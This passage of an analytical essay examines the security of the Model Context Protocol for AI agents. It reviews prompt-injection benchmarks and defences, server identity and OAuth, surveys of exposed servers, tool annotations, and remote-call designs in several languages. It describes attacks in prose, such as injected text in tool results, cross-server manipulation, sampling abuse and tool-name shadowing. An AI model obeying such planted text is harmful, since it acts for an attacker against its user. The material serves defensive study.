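Many of these attacks would also work on an agent whose developer had written all the tools as ordinary functions. In *Breaking the Protocol*, Maloyan and Namiot (2026) tried to measure how much MCP adds. They ran 847 attack scenarios, 710 from two existing collections and 137 new, with five MCP servers and three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. For comparison, they gave the models equivalent tools as direct function calls. They kept the tools' behaviour, the attack texts and the prompting method the same, and added delays to match MCP's.

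| Kind of attack | Success with direct calls | Success through MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in data that a server offers for reading | 31.2% | 47.8% |
| Manipulated tool results | 28.4% | 52.1% |
| One server influencing calls to another | 19.7% | 61.3% |
| Sampling requests | No equivalent | 67.2% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% |

Maloyan and Namiot concluded that MCP's architecture raises attack success by 23 to 41%, but their table shows increases of 16.6 to 41.6 percentage points, and the overall rate doubles.

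The cause of the doubling is unclear. The model normally receives an MCP tool in the same form as any other, so if the text was the same in both conditions, it should have responded in much the same way. Maloyan and Namiot attribute the largest increase to the lack of isolation between MCP servers, but direct functions share the model's context too. Perhaps their MCP software presented the tools or results to the model differently. The paper does not isolate the part of the protocol responsible.

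Other research suggests that the software around a model matters less than the model. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) summarises one study that found significant differences between models but not between agent frameworks, and another in which the surrounding software explained only 0.5% of the variation in safety. These results make an effect of the size Maloyan and Namiot report more surprising, but they do not directly contradict it, because comparing frameworks with each other is different from comparing MCP with direct calls.

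The sampling result is easier to accept because direct functions have no sampling feature. Attack success rates ranged from 58.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 72.1% with Llama. Maloyan and Namiot also found that the rate rose from 47.8% with one connected server to 78.3% with five, with the attacker always controlling one of them.

They then measured what it costs to keep servers apart:

| Rule for passing data between servers | Successful attacks | Completed tasks |
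|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| The user must approve each transfer | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| No transfers | 8.7% | 61.8% |

A complete ban prevented most attacks but also about a third of the work agents could otherwise do. In the running example, it would stop a customer's ticket from changing an invoice, but also the agent from billing for the hours in the tickets. Asking the user looks like a good compromise, but the measurement assumed that users would review each request carefully. Maloyan and Namiot acknowledged that people may get into the habit of clicking "Allow". Simply instructing the model never to pass data between servers without confirmation reduced successful attacks only to 47.2%.

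The paper proposes an extension to MCP that asks the user by default, and reports that it reduces attacks between servers to 8.7%. In the comparison above, however, the complete ban produced that figure, while asking the user left 31.7%. The results therefore do not show that one setting can achieve both an 8.7% attack rate and an 87.4% completion rate.

### How newer models perform

Benchmarks have given mixed results on whether more capable models recognise attacks more easily. *Weighing the Envelope* reports that most of 20 agent setups were vulnerable to MCPTox, a collection of 1,348 malicious cases based on 45 real MCP servers, and that more capable models were often more vulnerable. This could be because they are better at following instructions, including an attacker's.

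*INFUSE*, a benchmark from October 2026, tested injected text on several model families. The attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time when judged by a model and 15.4% when scored by fixed rules. By the model judge's count, the success rate was 26.3% against GPT-5, 12.6% against the newer GPT-5.4, and 8.4% against the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. The rate against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, was 41.9%.

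Attacks also did damage when they failed. Attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded 8.4% of the time, one of the lowest rates, but the share of users' tasks it completed fell from 75.0% without an attack to 52.6% with one. The model refused almost no tasks, so refusals do not explain the drop. The billing agent, for example, might ignore the false discount in the ticket but never finish Harlow's invoice.

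Anthropic's newer models did much better in a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs in July 2026. The testers ran Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 through 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. The models ran in Claude Code's auto mode, in which software screens the agent's actions so that the user need not approve each one. Willison reports that none of the 720 attack attempts succeeded. This is the strongest published sign that developers can protect agents against prompt injection, but the test measured the models and the screening together, so the results don't separate their effects.

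It also leaves room for rare failures. If n independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate still compatible with that result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 720 attempts this limit is about 0.4%. But the attempts came from only 72 scenarios, and attempts at the same scenario are likely to succeed or fail together. Counting each scenario once raises the limit to about 4%. Even a 0.4% success rate could matter against a persistent attacker. If each ticket had an independent 0.4% chance of success, a person who filed 500 would have about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. This is why Willison considers a 99% detection rate a failing grade in security.

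Willison called for more independent confirmation and described an attack that auto mode might miss. A software package's instructions could tell a coding agent to run a second program that fetches some files before testing. Developers often give each other such instructions, and a model that examined only the instruction could not tell that the second program steals data.

Results also depend on the attacker. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the security company Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded agent tasks and used its own attack agent to write the injected text. Gray Swan had trained that agent against Claude models, so the report advises caution in comparing different models. A model may seem safer only because the attack agent had less training against it.

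### Is this only prompt injection?

A serious objection to blaming the interface is that every attack described here exploits the model's willingness to follow text from the wrong person. lbeurerkellner, who wrote Invariant Labs' original security note, took this view in a discussion of *The "S" in MCP Stands for Security*, arguing that the problem is "a special form of indirect prompt injection" rather than a failure to isolate the servers' code from one another, and that it arises because the agent places the specifications of all the installed servers in one context. If so, even a perfectly accurate label on every remote tool would not remove the weakness.

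For tool results, the objection is right. Harlow's remark about the discount would be just as persuasive if the user had written the ticket search. Anthropic itself had built the Claude web tool that the attack exploited. If the Trajectory Labs result holds up under further testing, better models and screening could prevent most attacks through tool results without any change to the interface.

Tool descriptions are a harder case because the model has to follow them to use the tools, so it cannot treat them purely as data. It could accept the ticket package's explanation of how to search tickets and disregard its claims about invoices. To do that, it needs to know which definitions come from the same party, but the host often discards this information. A label identifying the source of each definition would help, provided the model used it properly. It would also help with influence between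 servers, which results partly from the host's decision to put all the tools in one context.

The interface should handle changes to a tool's description after the user approves it. A model in a new conversation sees only the current description and cannot detect that the user approved a different one. Even a model that resisted every injected instruction could choose the wrong tool if the revised description misrepresented what the tool did. The host can compare the two versions because it received both.

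Sampling is the clearest fault in the interface, because the protocol lets a server label its message with the user's role. If a host passes such a message to the model unchanged, even a model that obeys only its user would follow the server's instructions.

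## What does the protocol reveal about who is on the other side?

A host can label each tool definition with its source only if it knows the source. For `send_invoice`, the host has a web address from its configuration, a certificate for that address, the name the server reports, and the server's descriptions of its tools. Some of this evidence is much easier to fake than the rest.

### Names and addresses

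Since the July 2026 revision, a server should identify itself in every result. It must also answer `server/discover` requests with its identity, its capabilities and the protocol versions it supports, according to the Model Context Protocol's list of changes. The server's author chooses the name, and the protocol does not check it. The protocol's tools specification warns that two servers may have the same name and that hosts should not rely on names to tell servers apart. A host that prefixes tool names therefore needs a prefix from elsewhere, such as the name the user typed when connecting the server.

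Without a reliable prefix, a malicious server could offer its own `send_invoice` tool and receive calls meant for the billing company. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) calls this tool-name shadowing. In the shadowing that Invariant Labs described, the call still goes to the right server.

A web address is harder to fake. Under TLS, the encryption behind `https` addresses, a remote server must present a certificate for its domain. This confirms that the host has reached the address in its configuration, but not that the address deserves trust. In Metere's words, "A valid certificate for evil.example is still a valid certificate." Many developers also use hosting platforms that give each customer an address under the platform's domain, and a certificate for such an address may reveal little about the customer. A local server has no certificate, and the host can identify it only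 by the command that launched it.

In October 2026 the MCP project finalised Server Cards, an optional extension that lets a website publish information about its MCP server for agents to find. Lumar's *MCP server card* describes adoption as "early pilots". A card on the billing company's website would connect the server to the company's domain, but the company would write the card itself.

### What OAuth proves, and to whom

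Most of the protocol's work on identity has gone into OAuth. When the user connects the billing server, the host sends them to an authorisation server, which handles logins. The user logs in and approves the access, the authorisation server issues a token, and the host attaches the token to each tool call. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, traces the changes through the protocol's revisions:

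| Revision | Rules for authentication |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | None; each developer decides |
| March 2025 | A framework based on OAuth 2.1 |
| June 2025 | Clients must specify which server a token is for |
| November 2025 | Clients can identify themselves through a document at a web address, the recommended method |
| July 2026 | Clients must check which authorisation server a response came from, if the response names one; the older method, in which clients register themselves with each authorisation server, is deprecated |

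The June 2025 rule protects against dishonest tool servers. Suppose the user also connects a remote help desk, which receives a token from the host and tries to use it at the billing company. The billing company can reject the token if it is marked for the help desk.

The July 2026 rule prevents confusion between authorisation servers. A host with many tool servers may deal with several authorisation servers, and an attacker could try to make it send one of them a login code that another issued. The host must now compare the issuer named in the response with the one it recorded earlier. It cannot always make this check, because authorisation servers are only advised to name themselves. Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* notes that none of these ideas is new to OAuth, and that the revision makes existing trust relationships more explicit.

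These rules mainly help a server decide whether to accept a caller. A successful login shows the billing company that the user approved the agent's access, but it doesn't show the host that the company is honest, or even that the site belongs to the company. An impostor with a similar web address could also run an authorisation server, so the login could succeed there too.

In its August 2026 roadmap, Model Context Protocol proposes a standard way for servers to recognise and trust the identities of agents. The roadmap's reason is that authorisation currently "assumes a person with a browser at consent time", while the caller is increasingly a program acting for a user who isn't present.

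### Two surveys of servers on the internet

A server's login rules also matter to the agents that use it. If strangers can run commands on a server, they may be able to change what it returns to everyone else.

Zhou and colleagues published the larger survey in May 2026. They used FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for machines on the internet, to look for traces of MCP, and found 28,715 distinct combinations of address and port. They sent each one the opening message of an MCP connection and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 and found one that was not an MCP server.

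| What the server required | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No authentication | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

These figures count endpoints, so an abandoned test endpoint counts as much as a service with thousands of users. Some services are also counted more than once. Zhou and colleagues examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers more closely and discarded 387 as redundant, for example because several belonged to one deployment.

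The same selection process affects their finding that all 119 servers they tested had flaws. They excluded 316 servers because strict corporate access controls prevented testing, and these may have been better protected. They also chose only servers that let clients register themselves. Of the 119, 96.6% had a flaw in this feature, but the figure doesn't cover servers without it.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested how servers behave as well as whether they require a login. Padilla, an independent researcher, gathered candidate servers from eleven sources, including certificate records, package registries and directories of MCP servers, and scanned them four times between 15 and 24 July 2026. The scans confirmed 640 distinct servers, and Padilla ran automated tests on 414 of them. Some tests hid commands in a tool's arguments or tried to make the server contact internal cloud services.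 Another requested the list of tools twice to see whether the definitions had changed without notice. After checking the most serious results by hand, Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities to the servers' maintainers.

The best-known figure from this audit is that 380 of the 414 servers, or 91.8%, lacked OAuth. Padilla in places calls these servers unauthenticated, but some servers without OAuth used fixed tokens or API keys. In the one scan that counted servers whose tools needed no credential at all, the total was 106 of 464, or 23%. Padilla also writes in the ethics section that the tests covered only servers with no authentication requirement, which would exclude most OAuth servers from the start. Zhou and colleagues' figures imply that about 70% of servers lack OAuth, which is a better estimate for the internet as a whole.

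Across the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that appeared to run operating-system commands without requiring a login. The count relied on the tools' names, descriptions and schemas, and Padilla sent only harmless test commands, so it does not show that an attacker could take over every server.

Padilla also found that 193 of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, or 41.6%, no longer responded as MCP servers three days later. Many were probably short-lived experiments, and an established billing company is unlikely to disappear like this. But an address alone is weak evidence of identity. If a server goes offline and another appears at the same address, a host that stored only the address cannot detect whether the operator has changed.

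### Attested admission

Metere argues that many organisations need to verify that they have authorised a server to provide tools, and what sensitivity of data it may receive, but that neither TLS nor OAuth establishes this. Metere's company, Enclawed, makes an agent host that checks both before the first tool call.

In this design, a server publishes a short signed document at a fixed path on its website. The document gives the server's ID, publisher, version and clearance level (such as "internal" or "restricted"). The host looks up the signing key in a list that its owner has approved. It checks that the key has not expired and is allowed to sign for that clearance level, verifies the signature, and checks that the clearance is high enough for the task. The document may also list the hostnames for which it is valid, which stops a malicious server from using a copy of another server's document.

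Even after admitting a server, the host allows only the tools on its list for that server and refuses any others the server advertises. The stricter version of Enclawed's software blocks the connection when a check fails, while the open version gives a warning and leaves the decision to the host.

Metere had a language model generate 27,025 distinct disguised tool names and 14,378 forged documents, and the software rejected them all. This mainly confirms that the code works as intended. A tool name must match the list exactly, and the model had no approved signing key, so a more capable model would have done no better. An earlier test was more informative because it exposed a weakness in how the software tied a document to a web host, which Metere then fixed. Nobody outside the company conducted these tests.

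Persuading servers to take part is harder. Metere built the system so that Enclawed's agent could use Google's Gmail, Calendar and Drive servers, but Google does not publish a signed document of this kind. For these servers, the software skips that check and relies on Enclawed's own signed extension and the list of permitted tools, so the assurance comes from Enclawed rather than Google.

Metere wants MCP's maintainers to adopt a common format, because a host can use a signed document only if it can already read the format and tell which keys to accept. Even if the format were widely adopted, a signature would show only that an approved party had vouched for the server. The server could still misuse the tools it was allowed to offer, and Metere leaves that problem to other safeguards.

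### Four hints about behaviour

A host also needs to know what a tool does. MCP's tool annotations, introduced in March 2025, include four yes-or-no hints. Model Context Protocol gives their meanings and defaults in its March 2026 post. The last two columns show values that honest developers might choose for the example tools:

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | `search_tickets` | `send_invoice` |
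|---|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | False | True | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True | Not relevant | False |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call has no further effect | False | Not relevant | False |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with an open set of outside entities | True | Debatable | True |

If a server provides no annotations for a tool, the host should assume by default that the tool may make destructive changes, is unsafe to repeat and interacts with the outside world.

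Even annotations set in good faith can lead a host to skip a warning the user needs. Sending an invoice adds a record and deletes nothing, so the billing company can reasonably set `destructiveHint` to false. A host that warns users only about destructive tools would then send a €9,000 invoice without a warning, although nobody can unsend the email.

The right value of `openWorldHint` for `search_tickets` is debatable because the package searches only a copy stored on the laptop, but strangers wrote the tickets. The March post says "external" may mean outside the machine or outside the company's network, depending on where the server runs. It advises hosts to treat whatever counts as external for a tool as a possible source of untrusted content, but the package's author might not consider a local file external.

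None of the hints indicates where a tool runs or who operates it. A remote server that searches only its own database could set `openWorldHint` to false, while a local program that fetches web pages should set it to true.

### What use is a hint from an untrusted server?

Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised the main difficulty when reviewing the original proposal. Spahr-Summers wrote that the information would be very useful if it could be trusted, but that it was unclear "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable". Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, thought clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the display title. Under the compromise adopted in the specification, annotations are only hints, which clients are to distrust unless they trust the server. Each client decides how much weight to give them.

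The cautious defaults make Spahr-Summers's question harder to answer. Because each default assumes the worst, a server can change the host's assumptions only by offering reassurance, for example that a tool is read-only or safe to repeat, and a dishonest server would offer the same reassurance. An admission that a tool is destructive would be believable from any server, since lying about it would gain the server little, but the host should already have assumed it. The four hints from an untrusted server should therefore never change the behaviour of a host that follows the defaults strictly. But according to the March post, many servers omit annotations and clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults, so an admission may still help with a client that applies them loosely.

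Trust can also be a matter of degree. Suppose a host is deciding whether to skip the confirmation prompt for a tool marked read-only. Let q be the probability that the mark is false and the call does harm, L the resulting loss, and c the cost of interrupting the user. If the user would have caught the problem, skipping the prompt is worthwhile when

q × L < c

If the prompt takes six seconds and the user's time is worth €60 an hour, c is €0.10. With a possible loss of €1,200, q has to be below 1 in 12,000. A company might be that confident about a server its own staff run. A good record is weaker evidence about a stranger's server, because a dishonest operator can label tools correctly until a lie becomes profitable.

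In March 2026, the maintainers answered that hints have several modest uses. A company that runs both the host and the server can use them to decide which calls need confirmation. A policy program can combine them with other evidence, for example to block tools that reach external systems once the agent has read private data. A display title is useful even from an untrusted server, because the worst outcome is a misleading name. But a server can mark a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files, so the maintainers tell hosts to rely on network controls or sandboxing for guarantees.

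The maintainers judge new annotations by asking whether each is "a hint or a contract". A hint informs a decision and should remain useful even if some servers get it wrong. An annotation that is valuable only when true is a contract, and something outside the annotation has to enforce it. By this test, `readOnlyHint` is a hint when it is used to decide which tool appears first in a menu, but a contract when it is used to let an agent work unsupervised on a company's accounts, although the field has the same name and value in both cases.

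This distinction is sound, but its effect depends mostly on the specification's exception for "trusted servers", and the host has to decide which servers qualify. The March post reports that most clients trust any server the user has installed. Under that policy, a user who installs the ticket package to search tickets also accepts its author's claims about every tool in it. The post also found that no MCP client displayed annotations in its approval prompts, so even accurate annotations did not help users decide what to approve.

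### Proposals to extend the annotations

Several contributors want annotations to describe data as well as tools. The most ambitious proposal, SEP-1913, comes from developers at GitHub and OpenAI who found gaps while running MCP in production. According to a November 2025 summary on the discussion page for a related proposal, *SEP-1862*, SEP-1913 would let a server mark results as sensitive, private or possibly malicious, and attribute them to a source. When a search returns several items, the server could mark each one separately. The marks would also stay with the data in later requests.

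These marks would avoid part of Spahr-Summers's problem. A warning that a support ticket came from a stranger is useful even if the host doesn't fully trust the server, because acting on it makes the host more careful. If GitHub's server had marked text from public issues as untrusted and text from private repositories as private, hosts would have had the information they needed to stop the 2025 GitHub leak. But a host could not treat an unmarked result as safe, since a dishonest or careless server might omit the mark.

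SEP-1862 addresses a different weakness. A tool that can either read or delete files has to be labeled destructive even when an agent uses it only to read. Under the proposal, the host would query the server before a call to find out how the tool would behave with the call's arguments. The answer would be more precise than the label, but it would still be the server's own unverified description.

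None of this had become part of the protocol by late 2026. In April, Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* set up an interest group to consider the proposals together. The charter listed SEP-1862, SEP-1913 and two others as drafts, and allowed the group to make recommendations but not binding decisions. The protocol's July revision did not change tool annotations, and in late November none of the four proposals was yet on Model Context Protocol's list of accepted and final proposals.

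### Agents as peers, and tools from web pages

Two other designs make the other party more visible. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025 and then handed to the Linux Foundation, connects agents to each other. Each agent publishes an agent card containing its name, web address, skills, login requirements and, optionally, the organisation that provides it. A calling agent sends a message, and the other agent either answers directly or opens a task with an ID and a status, such as working, waiting for input, completed or rejected.

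A2A treats agents as opaque, so one agent doesn't see another's tools, memory or plans. Location transparency would hide that there is another party at all, but an A2A caller knows that it is dealing with a separate agent that may take a long time, ask questions or refuse. This is close to what Schantz wanted in 1975 instead of remote procedure calls. If the billing company offered an A2A agent, its refusal to send an invoice would have its own status, whereas an MCP tool would normally report the refusal as error text for the model to interpret.

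An agent card is still a self-description. A2A lets an agent's provider sign the card, but the signature shows only that the holder of a particular key approved it, not that it is accurate. *AI Catalog*, a format for listing agent cards, MCP server manifests and other AI resources, defines a "Trust Manifest" to carry verifiable evidence of identity and origin. A host can also hide much of what A2A discloses by wrapping a remote agent as a tool, so that the host's model again sees only a name, a description and a schema.

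WebMCP is a proposed browser feature that engineers at Google and Microsoft have developed through a World Wide Web Consortium community group. It lets a web page register tools that an agent in the browser can call. The browser can determine the page's origin, which consists of the protocol, host name and port in its address, for example `https://billing.example`. Browsers already use origins to stop one site's scripts from reading another site's data, and a page cannot simply declare a different one. If the billing company's page offered `send_invoice`, the browser could give the agent the tool's origin without relying on the site's own description.

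The tool's code would run on the user's laptop, but within the browser's restrictions. Unlike the ticket package, it could not open the Harlow contract unless the user gave the page access to it. WebMCP thus separates where code runs from what it is allowed to do, while a local MCP server normally does not.

An origin identifies a website, not the people behind it. A script loaded from an advertiser usually runs with the page's origin, so a tool registered by that script would appear to come from the billing company. A tool from a reputable site can also return text that strangers wrote there. The host already has an equivalent of the origin for a remote MCP server, which is the server's web address. But WebMCP has the browser associate an origin with every tool, while MCP leaves it to each host to keep the address with the tool's definition. MCP has no equivalent of the origin for a package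 on the laptop.

### Location, operator and permissions

An interface could tell a host where a tool runs, who operates it and what it may do. Different parties can vouch for each of these facts:

| Fact | Who can vouch for it | `search_tickets` | `send_invoice` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it runs | The host, for the first connection only | A subprocess on the laptop | A server at a web address |
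| Who operates it | Someone who has checked, such as a certificate authority, a package registry or the user's employer | The user, running code from a publisher that a registry may identify | Whoever controls the web domain |
| What it may do | Whoever enforces the limits | The operating system, which allows whatever the user's account allows | The authorisation server, for the user's account; nobody on the laptop, for the company's own systems |

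The host can determine where it sent a call, because it launched the subprocess or opened the web connection, but not what happens to the call afterward. The ticket package could forward every search to a server abroad, and the host would still correctly report that the tool was running on the laptop. Only the package's author, or someone watching its network traffic, could tell that the searches were being forwarded.

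To identify a server's operator, the host needs information from outside the protocol. A certificate authority checks who controls a domain, but the user or their employer still has to know that the domain belongs to the right billing company. For packages, the MCP Registry, the project's public directory, requires a publisher to prove control of the GitHub account or domain that appears in the server's name. This would stop a stranger from publishing under the billing company's domain, but not from registering a similar domain and using that instead.

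A server's annotations can describe what a tool is meant to do, but the tool's permissions depend on the systems that grant them. If the user's token allows the agent to create draft invoices but not send them, the billing company's server should reject an attempt to send one, regardless of the tool's description. The host has to trust the company to enforce that limit. On the laptop, the host can enforce limits itself. If it confines the ticket package to one folder and blocks its network access, the host knows that the package cannot itself read the contract or send the tickets elsewhere, even if every annotation is false.

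## Can the programming interface mark a call as remote?

A host that knows where a tool runs and who operates it can put those facts into the code that calls the tool. Waldo and colleagues wanted programmers to see the difference between local and remote calls. Several languages and libraries have since been designed to show that difference, and they vary in what they make visible.

### Java's compulsory exception

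Java's remote method invocation (RMI) lets a program call methods on an object on another machine. In *A Distributed Object Model for the Java System*, Wollrath, Riggs and Waldo (1996) set out to make remote calls "seamless" and also to make clear how they differ from local calls.

A developer starts with an interface, which lists the operations an object offers. A remote interface must extend a built-in one called `Remote`, which is empty and serves only as a mark. Each of its methods must also declare that it may throw a `RemoteException`:

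```java
public interface Billing extends Remote {
    void sendInvoice(String customer, int amountEur)
        throws RemoteException;
}

// In the calling program:
try {
    billing.sendInvoice("Harlow Ltd", 1200);
} catch (RemoteException e) {
    // The company may or may not have sent the invoice.
}
```

The call looks exactly like a local one, and only the code around it differs. Java's compiler rejects a program that neither catches the exception nor declares that it passes it on, so the programmer cannot forget that the connection may fail. They can still respond badly by leaving the catch block empty or repeating the call. Wollrath and colleagues warned that after this exception the client has "little to no information on the outcome of the call". Their example was a bank account, where repeating a deposit or withdrawal is unsafe.

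The rule kept Java's `equals` method from comparing the contents of remote objects. That comparison would need a remote call, but the declaration of `equals`, which every Java object has, does not include `RemoteException`. The designers therefore made `equals` check only whether two remote references lead to the same object. O'Reilly's *Java Distributed Computing* lists another drawback, that developers must alter an existing interface before they can use it remotely. Waldo and colleagues would probably have called that a benefit, since it makes developers reconsider the interface before the object becomes remote.

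An RMI interface shows that an object is remote, but not whether the caller should trust it. The declaration of `sendInvoice` is the same whether another company runs the billing object or the user runs it on a rented server. RMI could even load stub code onto the client while the program was running, which the remote interface doesn't show. The designers relied on the security features of Java's runtime to make this safe.

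### Two kinds of call in E

E, the language that Miller and colleagues describe, changes the call itself. A full stop makes an immediate call, and an arrow makes what they call an eventual send:

```text
def total := invoice.getTotal()           # runs now and returns a value
def receipt := billing <- sendInvoice("Harlow Ltd", 1200)   # returns a promise

when (receipt) -> {
    println("Sent")
} catch problem {
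    println("No confirmation")
}
```

In E, an eventual send returns a promise, which stands for a result that has not arrived yet. The program continues without waiting. E runs the `when` block if the result arrives, and the `catch` block if the other side reports an error or the connection breaks.

E groups objects into vats. Each vat has a single thread and its own message queue, and fails as a unit. Immediate calls work only within a vat, and E throws an exception if a program tries one on an object in another vat. This stops the program from treating a remote object as local by mistake, although the programmer may discover the error only when the program runs. The arrow also works within a vat, so code that uses it keeps working if the object later moves to another vat.

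When the connection between two vats breaks, every reference across it breaks too, and stays broken after the network recovers. Messages sent along one reference arrive in order until the break. If a program sent three, the other side received either none, only the first, the first two, or all three, and the sender does not know which. To continue, the program has to make a new connection and reconcile its records with the other side's.

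The arrow tends to spread, because code that receives a promise must use arrows on it and gets further promises back. Miller, in *Taxonomy of Messaging Primitives*, calls this a "contagion of eventual-ness". E also forbids programs from creating threads, so programmers have to restructure some recursive algorithms or give them their own vat. Promises can also end up waiting for each other in a circle. Miller and colleagues knew of only two such bugs across the work of perhaps 60 programmers and two large systems, though they conceded that others might have gone undetected.

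The arrow marks a possible crossing from one vat to another, but not necessarily to another machine or owner, since one laptop can run several vats. E handles trust separately, through references. A program can affect only the objects it holds references to, as in Miller and colleagues' account manager example.

### Akka's single form

Akka, a library for building programs from components called actors, has one form for local and remote messages:

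```scala
billing ! SendInvoice("Harlow Ltd", 1200, replyTo)
```

The exclamation mark sends a message and returns no result. If the billing actor answers, it sends another message to the address in `replyTo`. Akka's *Location Transparency* describes this approach as going "from remote to local by way of optimization". The designers assumed that every message crosses a network, and the library optimizes the case where both actors share a process. A textbook chapter from Manning defends this approach by arguing that scheduling a task to run later on the same machine is not fundamentally different from sending a packet to another machine.

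This is location transparency, but every call takes the form of a remote one, so it does not mislead the programmer about failure. The interface makes clear that the answer comes separately, if at all. This puts a burden on local code, because any message that might cross the network must be in a form that can travel, and the whole program must allow for delays that could last minutes. Even within one process, where messages almost never get lost, Akka offers no firm guarantee of delivery. Waldo and colleagues had objected to this burden on local code.

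Akka's programming interface does not mark whether a call is remote or whether it crosses a trust boundary. Its remote communication is designed for systems that can each open a connection to the other, with neither acting only as a client. That suits one organisation's cluster better than a laptop and a billing company. Akka recommends HTTP for communication between clients and servers. The library itself still needs the location of every machine in a cluster, so its cluster traffic must bypass a service mesh, a layer of network software that hides such details.

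### Promise pipelining in Cap'n Proto

Kenton Varda, the creator of the data-exchange system Cap'n Proto, objected to conventional remote calls mainly because of latency. Posting as kentonv (2013), Varda wrote that hiding latency behind "what looks like a normal function call only makes the problem worse". Cap'n Proto's calls return promises, as E's do, and a program can call a method on a result that it has not yet received. This is promise pipelining, which E also has. Suppose the billing company offers one operation that drafts an invoice and another that issues it:

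```cpp
auto request = billing.createDraftRequest();
request.setCustomer("Harlow Ltd");
request.setAmountEur(1200);
auto draft = request.send();                             // a promise
auto issued = draft.getInvoice().issueRequest().send();  // does not wait
issued.wait(waitScope);
```

The client sends both requests together, and the server applies the second to the result of the first, so two dependent calls take one round trip. Cap'n Proto (2013) demonstrated this with a calculator that offered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division as separate remote operations. In a traditional system, this would be a bad interface because each step of a long calculation would wait for the one before, so designers would normally add a method that accepts the whole expression. With pipelining, the small methods are fast enough to use as they are.

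The programmer cannot forget the delay, because they must explicitly wait for a value or say what to do when it arrives. But they may lose a chance to intervene. In the example, the company may already have issued the draft by the time it reaches the laptop, even though the two steps may have been separate so that the draft could be checked first. Like RMI's exception, the promise does not show who runs the server.

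### Tools as functions in generated code

Twelve years later, Varda helped design a system in which remote tools look more like ordinary functions. In *Code Mode*, a September 2025 post from the cloud company Cloudflare, Varda and Pai proposed that models write programs that call MCP tools instead of requesting each call themselves. They reasoned that models have seen huge amounts of real code in training but only contrived examples of tool calls.

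Cloudflare's software fetches the tool definitions from an MCP server and converts them into function declarations in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with declared types. The tools' descriptions become comments. The model receives these declarations and a single tool, which runs code. When the model's program calls one of the functions, the host passes the call to the right MCP server and returns the result to the program. Only what the program prints reaches the model.

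Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* proposed much the same in November 2025, but with a folder for each server and a file for each tool. The model opens only the files it needs. Each folder is named after its server, so when a program imports a tool, the import shows which service the tool belongs to. In Cloudflare's published example, all the functions belong to an object called `codemode`.

Both designs save tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, because the results of intermediate calls don't have to pass through the model. In Anthropic's example, an agent attaches the transcript of a two-hour meeting to a sales record. With ordinary tool calls, the transcript passes through the model twice, which could add 50,000 tokens, whereas a program can copy it directly.

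Anthropic soon turned the idea into a product. *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* announced a feature that lets Claude write Python to call a developer's tools. The program pauses at each call until the developer's application supplies the result. If one program makes 20 calls, the model avoids at least 19 further rounds of reading and writing. According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Programmatic tool calling*, the feature can't call tools that Anthropic's own service connects through MCP, so a developer who wants to use MCP tools this way has to forward the calls to the MCP server.

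Cloudflare's 2026 version moves the program to the server. Carey's later post, also called *Code Mode*, describes an MCP server that covers Cloudflare's whole programming interface of more than 2,500 operations with two tools. The model uses `search` to find operations and `execute` to run a program that calls them. Pipelining sends a chain of calls to the server without waiting for each result, and this design sends loops and conditions as well. The program runs close to the services it uses, so it spends less time on the network. But if the reply to `execute` is lost, the host receives no indication of whether the program completed all, some or none of its steps.

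The reported savings vary a great deal with the work. The table includes a test by the research firm behind AIMultiple's *Code execution with MCP*:

| Source | What it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 proposal | An illustration with many tools | 2,000 tokens instead of 150,000 |
| Anthropic's 2025 launch | Complex research tasks | 27,297 tokens instead of 43,588, on average |
| AIMultiple | Ordinary MCP calls and generated code | 78.5% fewer input tokens, but 2.2 times as many output tokens |
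| Carey | Definitions for all of Cloudflare's operations | About 1,000 tokens instead of 1.17 million |
| Anthropic's current documentation | A project-management test with 75 tools | About 38% fewer input tokens, with the same accuracy |
| Anthropic's current documentation | Customer-service tests with one or two calls per turn | About 8% higher cost, with the same scores |

The largest savings come from comparisons with designs few people would use. Carey points out that 1.17 million tokens would not fit into the context of the most advanced models. The customer-service result tempers these savings, because a program saves nothing if the model has to think after every call.

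### What waiting and sandboxing provide

One could answer the charge that these systems hide the network by pointing out that the calls are asynchronous and that the programs run in a sandbox, which restricts what they can reach. Varda and Pai explicitly made the sandbox argument. Every function in their declarations returns a promise, so the asynchrony is visible, but they did not present it as a safeguard.

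The keyword `await` is a weak sign that a call is remote. Putting it before a call pauses the program until the result arrives, which marks the call as possibly slow, but programmers also use it for local work. In Anthropic's examples, a database query, a health check on a service in another region and the reading of a file in a temporary folder all have the same form. And because the next line runs only after the result arrives, the program can be read as a series of ordinary calls, which E's arrow was meant to prevent.

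Varda and Pai's sandbox offers more protection, because the generated program has no general access to the internet and can use only the MCP servers for which the host has given it an object called a binding. The host keeps the access tokens and adds them to requests itself, so the program cannot leak them. A binding, much like one of Hardy's capabilities, limits which parties the program can contact, but a program with a binding for the billing company can still bill Harlow twice.

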